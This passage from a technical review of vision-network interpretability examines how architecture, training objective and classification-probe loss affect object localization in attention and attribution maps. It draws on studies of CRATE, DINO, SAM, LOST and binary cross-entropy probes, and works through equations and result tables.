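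$$R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda \lVert Z\rVert_0.$$

Here $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the tokens to a fixed precision, which is high when the tokens are diverse. $R^c$ is the corresponding number of bits after projecting the tokens onto the subspaces with bases $U_k$, which is low when the tokens are compact within each subspace. The last term counts nonzero entries, so it favors sparse tokens.

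Each layer has two steps. The first reduces $R^c$ by an approximate gradient step, which turns out to look like attention:

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z) = c\sum_k U_k\,(U_k^\top Z)\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. An ordinary head learns separate matrices for queries, keys and values, whereas here $U_k^\top z$ serves as all three. Each token therefore draws most on the tokens it resembles within the subspace, and moves toward them.

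This also gives an attention map in CRATE a different meaning from one in an ordinary transformer. The most heavily weighted patches are those whose values point most strongly in the direction of the CLS token's own projection, because the inner product that sets the weight also measures how far the value points that way. The map is still only loosely related to the network's output, because later layers can change the result and the published code learns a separate output matrix instead of reusing $U_k$.

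The second step makes the tokens sparser. If $Z'$ is the output of the first step, $D$ a learned matrix and $\eta$ a step size, the layer returns

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z' + \eta D^\top (Z' - DZ') - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When $D$ is the identity matrix, the middle term vanishes. With the code's default values, $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, the step then subtracts 0.01 from every entry and removes what is negative, so a token (0.5, 0.005, −0.2) becomes (0.49, 0, 0).

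The compression goal determines the form of the layers but is not part of the training loss. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE with ordinary cross-entropy on the final CLS token, using gradient descent to fit $U_k$ and $D$ to the labels. Their experiment therefore changes the architecture while keeping the supervised objective.

### Object masks after supervised training

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k for 90 epochs, using the same optimizer and only center crops and random flips as preprocessing. They made masks from the CLS token's attention and compared them with the annotated objects in PASCAL VOC 2012 by mean intersection over union (mIoU), using the best head for each object class in an image.

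They also ran MaskCut, which separates objects by the similarity of patch features, on 5,000 COCO images. The table gives its AP50, the average precision when a detected box must overlap an annotated object by at least half. All networks use 8-pixel patches, and all scores are out of 100.

| Network and training | mIoU, small | mIoU, base | AP50, small | AP50, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, labels | 14.1 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
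| CRATE, labels | 23.9 | 23.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Self-supervision is therefore not necessary for object-shaped attention. Trained with labels alone, the small CRATE closes about three quarters of the mIoU gap between the supervised ViT and DINO, and a little over half of the AP50 gap. Strong color changes and blur, which might have explained DINO's advantage over DeiT, are not necessary either, since CRATE trained without them.

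Changing the architecture and changing the objective can each move attention onto objects. An ordinary ViT trained on the same labeled images as CRATE scored only 14.1, while a ViT of the same size trained with DINO scored 27.0. Success with one change does not rule out the other as the cause of a difference between two particular networks, so CRATE's result does not show that architecture explains the difference between supervised and self-supervised ViTs.

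Mask size limits the mIoU scores in this test. According to their appendix, Yu and colleagues keep the top 60% of patches in every map, which is too many for a small object, whereas Caron and colleagues keep the patches that hold 60% of the attention. If an object fills 16% of the picture, even a perfect map scores only 0.16/0.60, or 26.7%, under the fixed rule, while a random 60% mask scores about 14.5%. The objects vary in size, but scores from 14 to 27 could well span most of the range between a random map and a perfect one. The different mask rule may also be why DINO's ViT-S/8 scores 27.0 here and 44.7 in Caron and colleagues' test. CRATE's 23.9 can't be compared with the scores in that test.

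Yu and colleagues call CRATE the first supervised vision model in which segmentation emerges. This may be true of last-layer attention, but Walmer and colleagues found heads that follow objects in the middle layers of a supervised ViT. A layer-by-layer test with MaskCut partly answers this objection. CRATE's scores rose with depth, while those of the supervised ViT-B/8 improved only slightly and stayed far lower. But the test uses patch features, so it does not show whether CRATE's CLS attention beats a ViT's best middle-layer attention.

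### Which change to the transformer matters

CRATE replaces both main parts of a transformer layer, the attention block and the small network that follows it (the MLP). Yu and colleagues therefore also trained two hybrids, each with only one of the parts replaced. Together with CRATE and the standard transformer, the hybrids complete a two-by-two design within supervised learning. All four networks are small and use 8-pixel patches.

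| Attention block | Second block | Attention mIoU | Detection AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MLP | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | Sparsification step | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| Shared projection | MLP | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| Shared projection | Sparsification step | 23.9 | 2.1 |

For the attention maps, sharing one projection among queries, keys and values matters most. It adds 7.9 points next to an ordinary MLP and 5.5 next to the sparsification step. The sparsification step adds 4.3 points with ordinary attention and 1.9 with the shared projection. Object detection behaves differently, since neither change helps much alone and the two together raise AP50 from 0.1 to 2.1. (The main comparison lists 2.9 for what appears to be the same CRATE-S/8, so differences of less than a point mean little.)

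The strong effect on attention maps may only mean that CRATE's attention is easier to read out. A CRATE head measures how similar each patch is to the CLS token, whereas an ordinary head compares two separately learned projections. If a supervised ViT's CLS token also resembled the object's patches more than the background, its attention weights might not show it. A similarity map computed from the ViT's own features would test this. The detection results suggest that easier readout is not the full explanation, because MaskCut does not use CLS attention.

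Parameter count is unlikely to explain CRATE's advantage. CRATE shares matrices, which makes it smaller than a ViT of the same width and depth, and smaller self-supervised networks often localize better. But among the supervised ViTs in this experiment, the base model does better than the small one. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?*, a longer paper than the 2023 one that introduced CRATE under the same main title, lists 22.8 million parameters for CRATE-Base and 22.1 million for ViT-Small. With 8-pixel patches, CRATE-Base scores 23.6 mIoU and ViT-Small scores 14.1.

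CRATE's maps were clearer, but its accuracy was lower. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CRATE-B reached 79.5% and ViT-B 85.8%, though this ViT has far more parameters.

### Changing only the optimizer

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, kept both the labels and the ordinary ViT. They added sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which looks for weights $w$ whose whole neighborhood has a low training loss:

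$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

Finding the worst point in the neighborhood exactly is too expensive, so SAM moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest,

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}.$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) estimates which point within distance $\rho$ of the current weights has the highest loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss at distance $d$ from one minimum is $100d^2$ and from another is $d^2$. Both minima have a loss of zero, but with $\rho = 0.1$ the highest nearby losses are 1 and 0.01, so SAM favors the second.

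With this optimizer, ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.6% to 79.9%, and the largest curvature of its loss fell from 738.8 to 20.9. ViT-S/16 gained 3.7 points, reaching 78.1%, but ResNet-152 gained only 0.8 points, so the optimizer's benefit depends on the architecture.

There is much less evidence on attention. Chen and colleagues show ViT-S/16's last-layer CLS attention, averaged over the heads, on example images and describe the maps from the SAM-trained network as "visually improved". They give no localization score and no comparison with DINO, so these examples do not establish that SAM generally moves a supervised ViT's attention onto objects.

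If a larger test confirmed the observation, the same architecture would be able to learn such attention from the same labels. Whether the objective stayed the same depends partly on how it is defined, because SAM is an optimizer but minimizes the worst loss in a neighborhood of the weights rather than the loss at one point. But SAM adds no new task and no information about the pictures, so the poor maps of an ordinary supervised ViT would not be an inevitable result of learning from labels.

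Better accuracy alone would probably not explain such an effect. Strong augmentation raised ViT-B/16's accuracy to 79.6%, almost as high as SAM did. It also made the loss flatter on average. After random changes to the weights, the loss was 1.23, compared with 0.96 for SAM and 6.66 for the plain network. But the worst-case curvature rose to 1,659. DeiT-S, whose recipe also relies on strong augmentation, has poor last-layer attention maps. Low worst-case curvature is therefore a more plausible explanation than accuracy or average flatness. Chen and colleagues show no attention maps for their augmented networks, which would test this directly.

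Their measurements are also relevant to the role of sparsity in CRATE. In most layers of ordinary ViTs, fewer than 10% of the neurons are active for a given picture. These neurons are different from the token entries that CRATE makes sparse, but sparse activity in general is not enough to give a supervised ViT object-shaped attention.

### One label-free objective on two architectures

The reverse design tests how much of DINO's behavior remains in a convolutional network. Caron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 with each of four label-free objectives for 300 epochs. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly by a nearest-neighbor vote.

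| Objective | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 62.9 | 62.0 | −0.9 |
| BYOL | 65.4 | 66.6 | +1.2 |
| SwAV | 65.4 | 64.7 | −0.7 |
| DINO | 65.6 | 72.8 | +7.2 |

Only DINO gains much in recognition from the transformer, but its attention masks on ViT-S/16 are no better than those of the other three methods. Whatever causes that gain therefore does not produce object-shaped attention.

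These accuracies don't measure where a ResNet-50 trained with DINO responds in an image. Caron and colleagues note that self-supervised convolutional networks also contain segmentation information, but that extracting it requires dedicated methods. A fair comparison therefore needs a method based on features, because both architectures have them.

*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduces LOST, a method for finding objects without labels that Darcet and colleagues later used in their test of registers. LOST compares the last-layer key vectors of a transformer's patches and counts two patches as connected if the inner product of their keys is at least zero. It starts from the patch with the fewest connections, on the assumption that patches of an object resemble one another and that the object covers less area than the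 background. If an image has nine background patches and three object patches, each connected only to its own group, a background patch has nine connections (including itself) and an object patch has three, so LOST starts on the object. It then adds similar patches that also have few connections, marks every patch that matches this group, and draws a box around the marked region that contains the starting patch.

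Siméoni and colleagues applied the method to several networks. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the box located an object correctly.

| Network | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 33.5 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 36.8 | 42.7 | 26.5 |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

Training ResNet-50 with DINO instead of labels adds 1.0 to 3.6 points. Keeping DINO but replacing ResNet-50 with the transformer adds 21 to 25 points. The label-free objective alone is therefore not enough to produce features that separate objects well under this test.

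LOST probably favors transformers somewhat. Siméoni and colleagues used attention keys because they gave the best results, but ResNet-50 has no keys, so they used its last convolutional layer instead. LOST also treats two patches as connected unless the inner product of their features is negative. If a ResNet's features are taken after the network sets negative values to zero, no inner product can be negative, and every patch is connected to every other unless the features are centered first. The result for a convolutional network therefore depends on how its features are prepared, which has little to do with what the network learned.

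The readout can change the score substantially even within the same transformer. When Siméoni and colleagues drew boxes from DINO's CLS attention instead of its keys, the VOC 2007 score fell from 61.9 to 45.8. That is still 9 points above ResNet-50 with DINO, but a method designed for convolutional features could narrow the gap.

### Limiting what a convolutional feature can see

A hard limit on how far information can travel is a more controlled change than switching to a transformer. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2025), in *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, built such a limit into ResNet-50. Their work concerns the receptive field, the square of pixels that can affect one position in a layer. For kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_i$, its width after $L$ layers is

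$$1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

After a 7-by-7 filter with stride 2, a 3-by-3 pooling step with stride 2 and a 3-by-3 filter, each feature depends on a patch of the image that is 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 = 19 pixels wide. Adding a 1-by-1 filter doesn't widen the patch. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the patch is about 425 pixels wide before the final averaging, so every local feature can in principle depend on the whole 224-pixel image.

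Aubret and colleagues replaced most 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters and adjusted the strides, which limited the receptive field to a region 99 pixels wide, about 20% of the picture's area. They added layers to keep the parameter count nearly equal (23.7 million against 23.5 million) and a small network after the final averaging. They trained both versions with BYOL and with their own extension, CO-BYOL, which also pulls each local feature of one view toward the whole-picture representation of another view.

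A local feature's gradient with respect to the image shows which pixels influence it. The ordinary ResNet-50 had many more pixels above 5% of the strongest gradient than the restricted one, but at 32% the difference was relatively small. Most of the influence on a local feature therefore came from a small neighborhood, even in the ordinary network, where the architecture allowed it to come from anywhere.

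This helps explain why maps of the last convolutional layer can be informative despite its very large theoretical receptive field. It also contrasts with transformers trained on whole-image objectives, whose late layers gather information from across the image. Under BYOL, the ordinary ResNet-50 largely did not use the full receptive field available to it.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. With BYOL on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy was 83.5% for the ordinary network and 83.9% for the restricted one. It fell to 80.7% when the restricted version lacked the added network after the averaging. With CO-BYOL on the full ImageNet, a plain average of restricted local features reached 71.2%, against 71.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A network can recognize objects well from a collection of parts, so a heatmap that covers the whole object does not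 show that any feature represents it as a whole.

CO-BYOL also illustrates how an objective can change influence maps without changing where the network attends. It makes the local features within an image more alike, and accuracy then falls less when some of them are missing. When Aubret and colleagues randomly removed 50% to 90% of the local features, CO-BYOL averaged 60.4% accuracy and BYOL averaged 54.5%, both with a standard ResNet-50. This redundancy will tend to lower the scores in an occlusion map, as with the two aircraft wings.

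This experiment has no supervised network for comparison and no object annotations. It shows how widely a local feature draws on the image, but not whether the pixels it draws on belong to the object.

### The two-by-two design as far as it is known

The table combines the results on location. A is the first architecture and B is the second. The label-free objective is DINO in the first three rows and BYOL in the last.

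| Architectures A and B | Measure | A, labels | A, no labels | B, labels | B, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 | LOST, VOC 2007 | 33.5 | 36.8 | missing | 61.9 |
| ViT-S/8 and CRATE-S/8 | Attention mIoU | 14.1 | 27.0 | 23.9 | missing |
| ViT-B/8 and CRATE-B/8 | MaskCut AP50 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 and restricted ResNet-50 | Localization score | missing | missing | missing | missing |

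Scores can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different metrics. LOST's score is a count of pictures, mIoU measures the overlap of masks, and AP50 also penalizes false detections. Caron and colleagues' Jaccard scores can't fill the gap in the first row because they come from CLS attention, which ResNet-50 does not have.

The longer CRATE paper trained CRATE with DINO, which completes the third row. Switching from labels to DINO adds 4.3 points in the ordinary ViT and 0.6 in CRATE, an interaction of −3.7. This suggests that the objective matters much less when the architecture already favors grouping similar patches, but the effect in CRATE also includes a change of data, because the supervised networks trained on ImageNet-21k and the DINO-trained CRATE on the smaller ImageNet-1K. The DINO-trained CRATE may also have trained poorly, since it used DINO's settings with only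 minimal changes and reached 67.4% with a linear probe, while a ViT-S/8 with about as many parameters reached 75.6%. Better settings might increase CRATE's gain from DINO and shrink the interaction.

In the second row, the small CRATE trained with DINO would need an mIoU of 36.8 for the training objective to have the same effect on it as on the ViT. If the fixed mask size limits scores to about 27, no network could reach that value, and the measure itself would create a negative interaction.

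The missing cell in the first row matters most for the original question. If the objective had the same effect in ViT-S/16 as in ResNet-50, a supervised ViT-S/16 would score 61.9 − 3.3 = 58.6 with LOST. The nearest available figures are Darcet and colleagues' scores for the larger DeiT III, 11.7 without registers and 27.1 with them. These scores come from different internal features, so they cannot fill the missing cell. But both are so far below 58.6 that the interaction is probably large and positive, meaning that removing the labels improves object localization much more in a ViT than in a ResNet-50. Running LOST on DeiT-S/16, with the same keys and images as for DINO, would measure the interaction without training a new network.

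## Experiments that change only the classification head or the labeled loss

LOST finds objects using only a network's features, but making a class attribution map for a self-supervised network requires a probe trained with labels. Gairola and colleagues tested how much the probe's training affects the map by comparing several probes on frozen networks trained in five ways (with labels, MoCo-v2, BYOL, DINO and CLIP). Two probes on the same frozen network receive identical features, so any difference between their maps comes from the probes.

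A linear probe with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes adds only about 2 million weights to the roughly 23 million in ResNet-50.

### The attribution methods

The main results on ResNet-50 use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. In a common version, given by Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, unit $i$ receives

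$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}^+$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer with negative values set to zero, and $R_j$ the share that unit $j$ has already received. A unit thus gets more of the score if it contributed more to the units above it.

Gairola and colleagues also used input times gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank picture), and Grad-CAM, as well as LIME and ScoreCAM, which alter the picture and record the change in the class score. They also trained B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain. A B-cos layer multiplies each linear output $w \cdot a$ by $|\cos(w,a)|^{B-1}$, so with $B > 1$ a unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble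 the inputs they respond to.

The scores below come from the grid pointing game with nine pictures per grid. An attribution map spread evenly over the grid would score about 11%.

### Why softmax leaves the map undetermined

Let $a$ be the frozen representation of a picture and $w_c$ the probe's weights for class $c$, so that the class score is $\hat y_c = w_c \cdot a$. Add the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class. Every score then rises by the same amount, $\Delta w \cdot a$, and softmax gives

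$$\frac{\exp(w_c \cdot a + \Delta w \cdot a)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot a + \Delta w \cdot a)} = \frac{\exp(\Delta w \cdot a)\exp(w_c \cdot a)}{\exp(\Delta w \cdot a)\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot a)} = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot a)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot a)}.$$

The predictions and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every image, but $w_c \cdot a$ changes, and so does the attribution map computed from it.

For example, a grid might have a dog in one cell and a car in the other, with a first feature active only on the dog and a second only on the car. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ for "dog" and $(-1,1)$ for "car" places all positive evidence for "dog" on the dog. Adding $(0,4)$ to both classes gives $(1,3)$ and $(-1,5)$. The difference between the two class scores does not change, but the dog now receives only 1 of the 4 units of positive evidence for "dog", so its localization score falls from 100% to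 25%.

Gairola and colleagues built such a pair for a real network. Both probes made the same predictions, but their LRP maps for the class "bighorn" scored 65.7% and 11.9%, the latter being about what an evenly spread map would score.

The problem also affects softmax classifiers in general, not only probes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the picture to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. They hypothesized that the gradients of ordinary classifiers still look sensible because the scores also work as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 to improve that model, the network's gradient maps became more structured, but its accuracy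 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

### What binary cross-entropy changes

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \log \sigma(\hat y_c) + (1-t_c)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat y_c)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

If all scores rise by $\delta$, the derivative of this loss with respect to $\delta$ is

$$\sum_c \big[\sigma(\hat y_c + \delta) - t_c\big],$$

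which increases steadily with $\delta$. For each picture the loss therefore has a single best shift, and moving away from it in either direction costs something. With scores of $(2,-2,-2)$, where the first class is correct, cross-entropy is 0.036 and binary cross-entropy 0.38. Raising all three scores by 2 leaves cross-entropy at 0.036 but increases binary cross-entropy to 1.40, because the two wrong classes now have a probability of one half each. The only shared vectors that a probe can still add for free are those with $\Delta w \cdot a = 0$ for every training picture, and these do not change any training score.

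Gairola and colleagues propose the shift as a hypothesis for why maps from cross-entropy probes localize badly. It shows that the loss permits bad maps, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c - t_c)\,a$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability. Probabilities and labels both sum to one, so

$$\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,a = 0,$$

and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this and similar conservation laws from symmetries of the loss. If the weights start as independent random numbers around zero, the average over 1,000 classes is about 32 times smaller than a typical weight, and it stays that small. Weight decay shrinks it further. Optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, can break the balance, but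 an ordinary cross-entropy probe is unlikely to drift to a large shared vector by accident.

A second difference between the losses, how strongly they penalize positive scores for wrong classes, could therefore matter more. Suppose a picture of a dog gets the scores 5 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and −3 each for "truck" and "boat". These sum to zero, so the probe has no shared shift on this picture. The cross-entropy loss is already low, since "dog" has a probability of 98%. But the score for "wolf" is positive, so a map for "wolf" would mark the dog as evidence. Binary cross-entropy penalizes that positive score and pushes it below zero. If the probe also has a bias, an added constant for each class, training can lower the score partly through the bias instead of the weights.

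To tell the two explanations apart, one could take a trained cross-entropy probe, subtract the average class weight vector from each class's weights, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and redraw the maps. If the localization score then matched that of the binary cross-entropy probe, the shared vector caused the difference.

Earlier work corrects the map instead of the probe. Gu and colleagues found that LRP maps in three well-known convolutional classifiers were almost identical for different classes, even randomly chosen ones. They attributed this to the pattern of active units, which is the same whichever class is being explained. To correct it, they subtract a second map, computed for the opposite concept (for example "non-zebra"), and keep only the positive values. If a method is linear in the class weights, subtracting the average map of the other classes also removes any vector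 that all the class weights share.

Explaining the probability instead of the class score has a similar effect. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla \hat y_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla \hat y_k\Big),$$

where anything added to all scores cancels. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this as a weighted contrast between classes. It also points out that the original study judged the maps by their effect on the class probability, a measure on which a method that starts from the probability has an obvious advantage.

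### Scores on ResNet-50

The table gives LRP scores on the grid test, in percent, for linear probes on frozen ResNet-50 networks. The supervised row comes from a separate table in the study's appendix.

| Pretraining | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9 | 32 | 23 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 |
| MoCo-v2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
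| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 |

Changing the probe's loss improved every network's localization by 18 to 40 points. With a cross-entropy probe, the supervised network scored slightly below an evenly spread map.

The probe loss also affects how much the training objectives appear to differ. The three self-supervised networks are within 4 points of one another with cross-entropy probes but span 26 points with binary cross-entropy probes. With binary cross-entropy, DINO is well ahead of BYOL, although both learn by self-distillation. The five networks rank in the same order under both losses, so the probe loss changes only the size of the differences here.

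For DINO, binary cross-entropy probes also raised scores in the energy pointing game on ordinary photographs, both with LRP and in B-cos networks. This check is important because an artificial grid of nine pictures has nine correct answers, which suits a loss that allows several classes at once better than a loss that assumes exactly one.

Gairola and colleagues report that the maps from binary cross-entropy probes were also more compact, and that predictions stayed more stable when they deleted pixels according to the maps. The deletion result is weaker evidence that the maps are more faithful, because the classifier changes along with the map. A probe whose predictions are harder to disturb would produce a more stable curve even if its map ranked the pixels no better. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that such tests should record the probability or the accuracy instead of the raw class score,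 because the score has the same arbitrary component as its gradient.

### Transformers, deeper probes and two exceptions

Binary cross-entropy probes also gave better-localized maps on vision transformers. For these networks, Gairola and colleagues added methods that combine attention weights across layers, and some of these methods also use gradients. The choice of probe loss can't affect plain attention maps because they need no probe. The transformer results show that the head's effect isn't limited to convolutional networks, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture, which would require an attribution method that works the same way on both kinds of network.

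Gairola and colleagues then replaced the linear probe with probes of two and three layers, because self-supervised training does not require features that a weighted sum can separate into the classes of a later task. A feature that responds to fur, for example, may be present for both dogs and cats. If a linear probe gives that feature a positive weight for "dog", the map for "dog" also highlights fur in the cat's cell. A probe with a hidden layer can combine fur with other features before computing the class score. The deeper probes improved accuracy and generally made the maps more specific to the class, especially when the probes consisted of B-cos layers. The B-cos probes also helped on conventional frozen networks.

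On conventional networks, Grad-CAM and input times gradient did not follow the general pattern. Input times gradient probably gains little from a better probe because gradients with respect to single pixels are very noisy in deep networks. Grad-CAM is harder to explain, because on a linear probe over averaged feature maps it weights each map by the corresponding probe weight, so a shared vector $\Delta w$ should affect it directly. It did improve in one case, when binary cross-entropy raised its score on the supervised ResNet-50 from 16% to 42%. With deeper probes, Grad-CAM may do worse because the layer it uses is further from the class score. Gairola and colleagues cite previous findings that it localizes much worse at earlier layers than at the last one.

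Maps from deeper probes are harder to interpret as evidence about the frozen network. A linear probe can only weight the features that the network already has, whereas a three-layer probe learns new features from labels. If the three-layer probe's map highlights the object, the network must have preserved the necessary information, but the probe may have learned to select the object.

### Does the head matter more than pretraining?

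The study's abstract claims that training the classification layer matters "much more than the pre-training scheme itself", and the poster by Gairola and colleagues repeats the claim. The LRP scores on ResNet-50 do not establish it. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised the scores of the four networks trained without class labels by 30 points on average. But with that loss, those four networks still range from 51 to 92, and the supervised network scores 32.

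The range of scores across several networks will usually be larger than the difference between two losses, so comparing each factor's share of the variance is fairer. Among the four networks pretrained without class labels, the probe loss accounts for about 52% of the variance in scores and pretraining for 45%. With the supervised network included, the shares are 35% and 63%. Neither factor clearly dominates, and which has the larger share depends on which networks are included.

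Gairola and colleagues base their argument on a wider set of results. No pretraining method was consistently best across the attribution methods, whereas binary cross-entropy helped with nearly all of them. This is a good reason to train probes with binary cross-entropy, but a weaker reason to say that pretraining matters less, because pretraining can have large effects that change direction from one attribution method to another. For example, if DINO's maps are the best under LRP and another network's are the best under a different method, both results still depend on pretraining.

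DINO leads the supervised ResNet-50 by 43 points with a cross-entropy probe, the usual choice, and by 60 with binary cross-entropy. DINO is therefore ahead on this test with either probe loss, but the choice of loss changes the estimated lead by 17 points. Differences in training recipe may also contribute to the lead, as in any comparison of pretrained networks.

### Class evidence and influence are different targets

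These results seem to contradict the RELAX maps of Wickstrøm and colleagues, on which a supervised ResNet-50 localized slightly better than SimCLR and SwAV. The two kinds of map measure different things. Suppose that hiding a region changes the representation by $\Delta a$. An occlusion map of influence records the length of that change, while the evidence for class $c$ is its component along the class weights, and

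$$|w_c \cdot \Delta a| \le \lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert \Delta a \rVert.$$

A region must influence the representation to be evidence for any class, but a region with strong influence can still be irrelevant to class $c$ if the change it causes is orthogonal to $w_c$. In a grid of nine pictures, each picture presumably affects the representation, so a correct influence map would mark all nine and score about 11%.

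The RELAX test also counted a hit on any annotated object, whereas the grid test counts only hits on the object of one class. A network whose features respond to many kinds of object at once could do well on the first test and badly on the second. This may explain the supervised network's results, but the studies also used different pictures and different self-supervised methods. Influence maps contain no class weights, so the softmax shift does not affect them.

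### A contrastive loss that keeps the labels

DINO differs from DeiT both in training without labels and in comparing views instead of scoring classes. A supervised contrastive loss separates these factors, since it compares pictures but uses labels to decide which ones belong together. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared it with cross-entropy. For picture $i$ the loss is

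$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot f_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(f_i \cdot f_a/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07,$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output for the picture and $P(i)$ the set of other pictures with the same label. They also tested the triplet loss, which takes one picture of the same class and one of another, and penalizes the network unless the first is closer by a set margin.

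Arrighi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, which has 50 classes and exact object outlines. They trained every combination from scratch five times, then added a linear probe to the contrastive networks. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern of variation in the last feature maps and uses no class score.

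The table gives the Grad-CAM results on ImageNet-S50. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, scored by the area under the prediction curve. Stability measures how similar the maps are before and after adding slight noise to the picture, and class similarity compares the maps for two classes on the same picture.

| Measure | Better | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
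| Accuracy (%) | higher | 89.2 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| Pixel flipping | lower | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Stability under noise | higher | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Class similarity | lower | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Complexity (entropy) | lower | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Hit rate | higher | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Attribution on the object | higher | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The supervised contrastive loss scored better than cross-entropy on pixel flipping, stability and complexity, on both data sets and with both kinds of map. Its maps were less specific to the class on both data sets, though the similarities on CIFAR10 were close to zero for all three losses. The triplet loss did well on CIFAR10 but scored worse than cross-entropy on several measures on ImageNet-S50, including pixel flipping.

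The location of the attribution hardly changed. The contrastive network had a hit rate of 0.85, against 0.84 for the cross-entropy network, and placed 5 percentage points more of its attribution on the object. With Eigen-CAM, the cross-entropy network was ahead by 3 points on both measures. Arrighi and colleagues call these results too noisy to interpret, although their closing paragraph lists agreement with the object outlines among the benefits of contrastive training.

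The noise seems smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports a spread of 0.37 around the hit rate of 0.84. A yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" 84% of the time has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} = 0.37$, so the reported spread appears to describe the variation between single pictures rather than the uncertainty of the average. With 500 test pictures, the standard error of the difference in hit rate between the triplet loss and cross-entropy would be below 0.03, and the actual difference is 0.17. The triplet network probably does localize worse, while cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss are about equal.

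The better pixel-flipping score has more than one possible cause. Arrighi and colleagues suggest that contrastive networks may simply behave more predictably on damaged pictures. If so, the test would measure their maps more reliably without the maps being more faithful. The training also differed in ways other than the loss. On ImageNet-S50, the contrastive networks trained with strong color changes, grayscale conversion and blur, while the cross-entropy network trained with only crops and flips. The optimizers also differed. On CIFAR10, the contrastive networks also trained for longer, with 500 epochs compared with 200 for cross-entropy.

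The study compares only against cross-entropy, so it includes no network trained without labels. SimCLR would be the natural addition because its loss has nearly the same form, except that $P(i)$ contains only another view of the same image. Training it on ImageNet-S50 with the same augmentation would show how much of a contrastive network's map depends on the labels.

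## What the internal features contain

A heatmap can miss an object that the network's features represent well. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that this happens even in DINO. Its last-layer CLS maps often contain spurious activations because the training objective makes the CLS token summarize the whole image. The relations between patches still contain information about objects.

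Researchers use probes to decode information from a network's internal features. If a probe correctly predicts a property of new pictures, the features contain information about that property.

### Decoding whether two patches share an object

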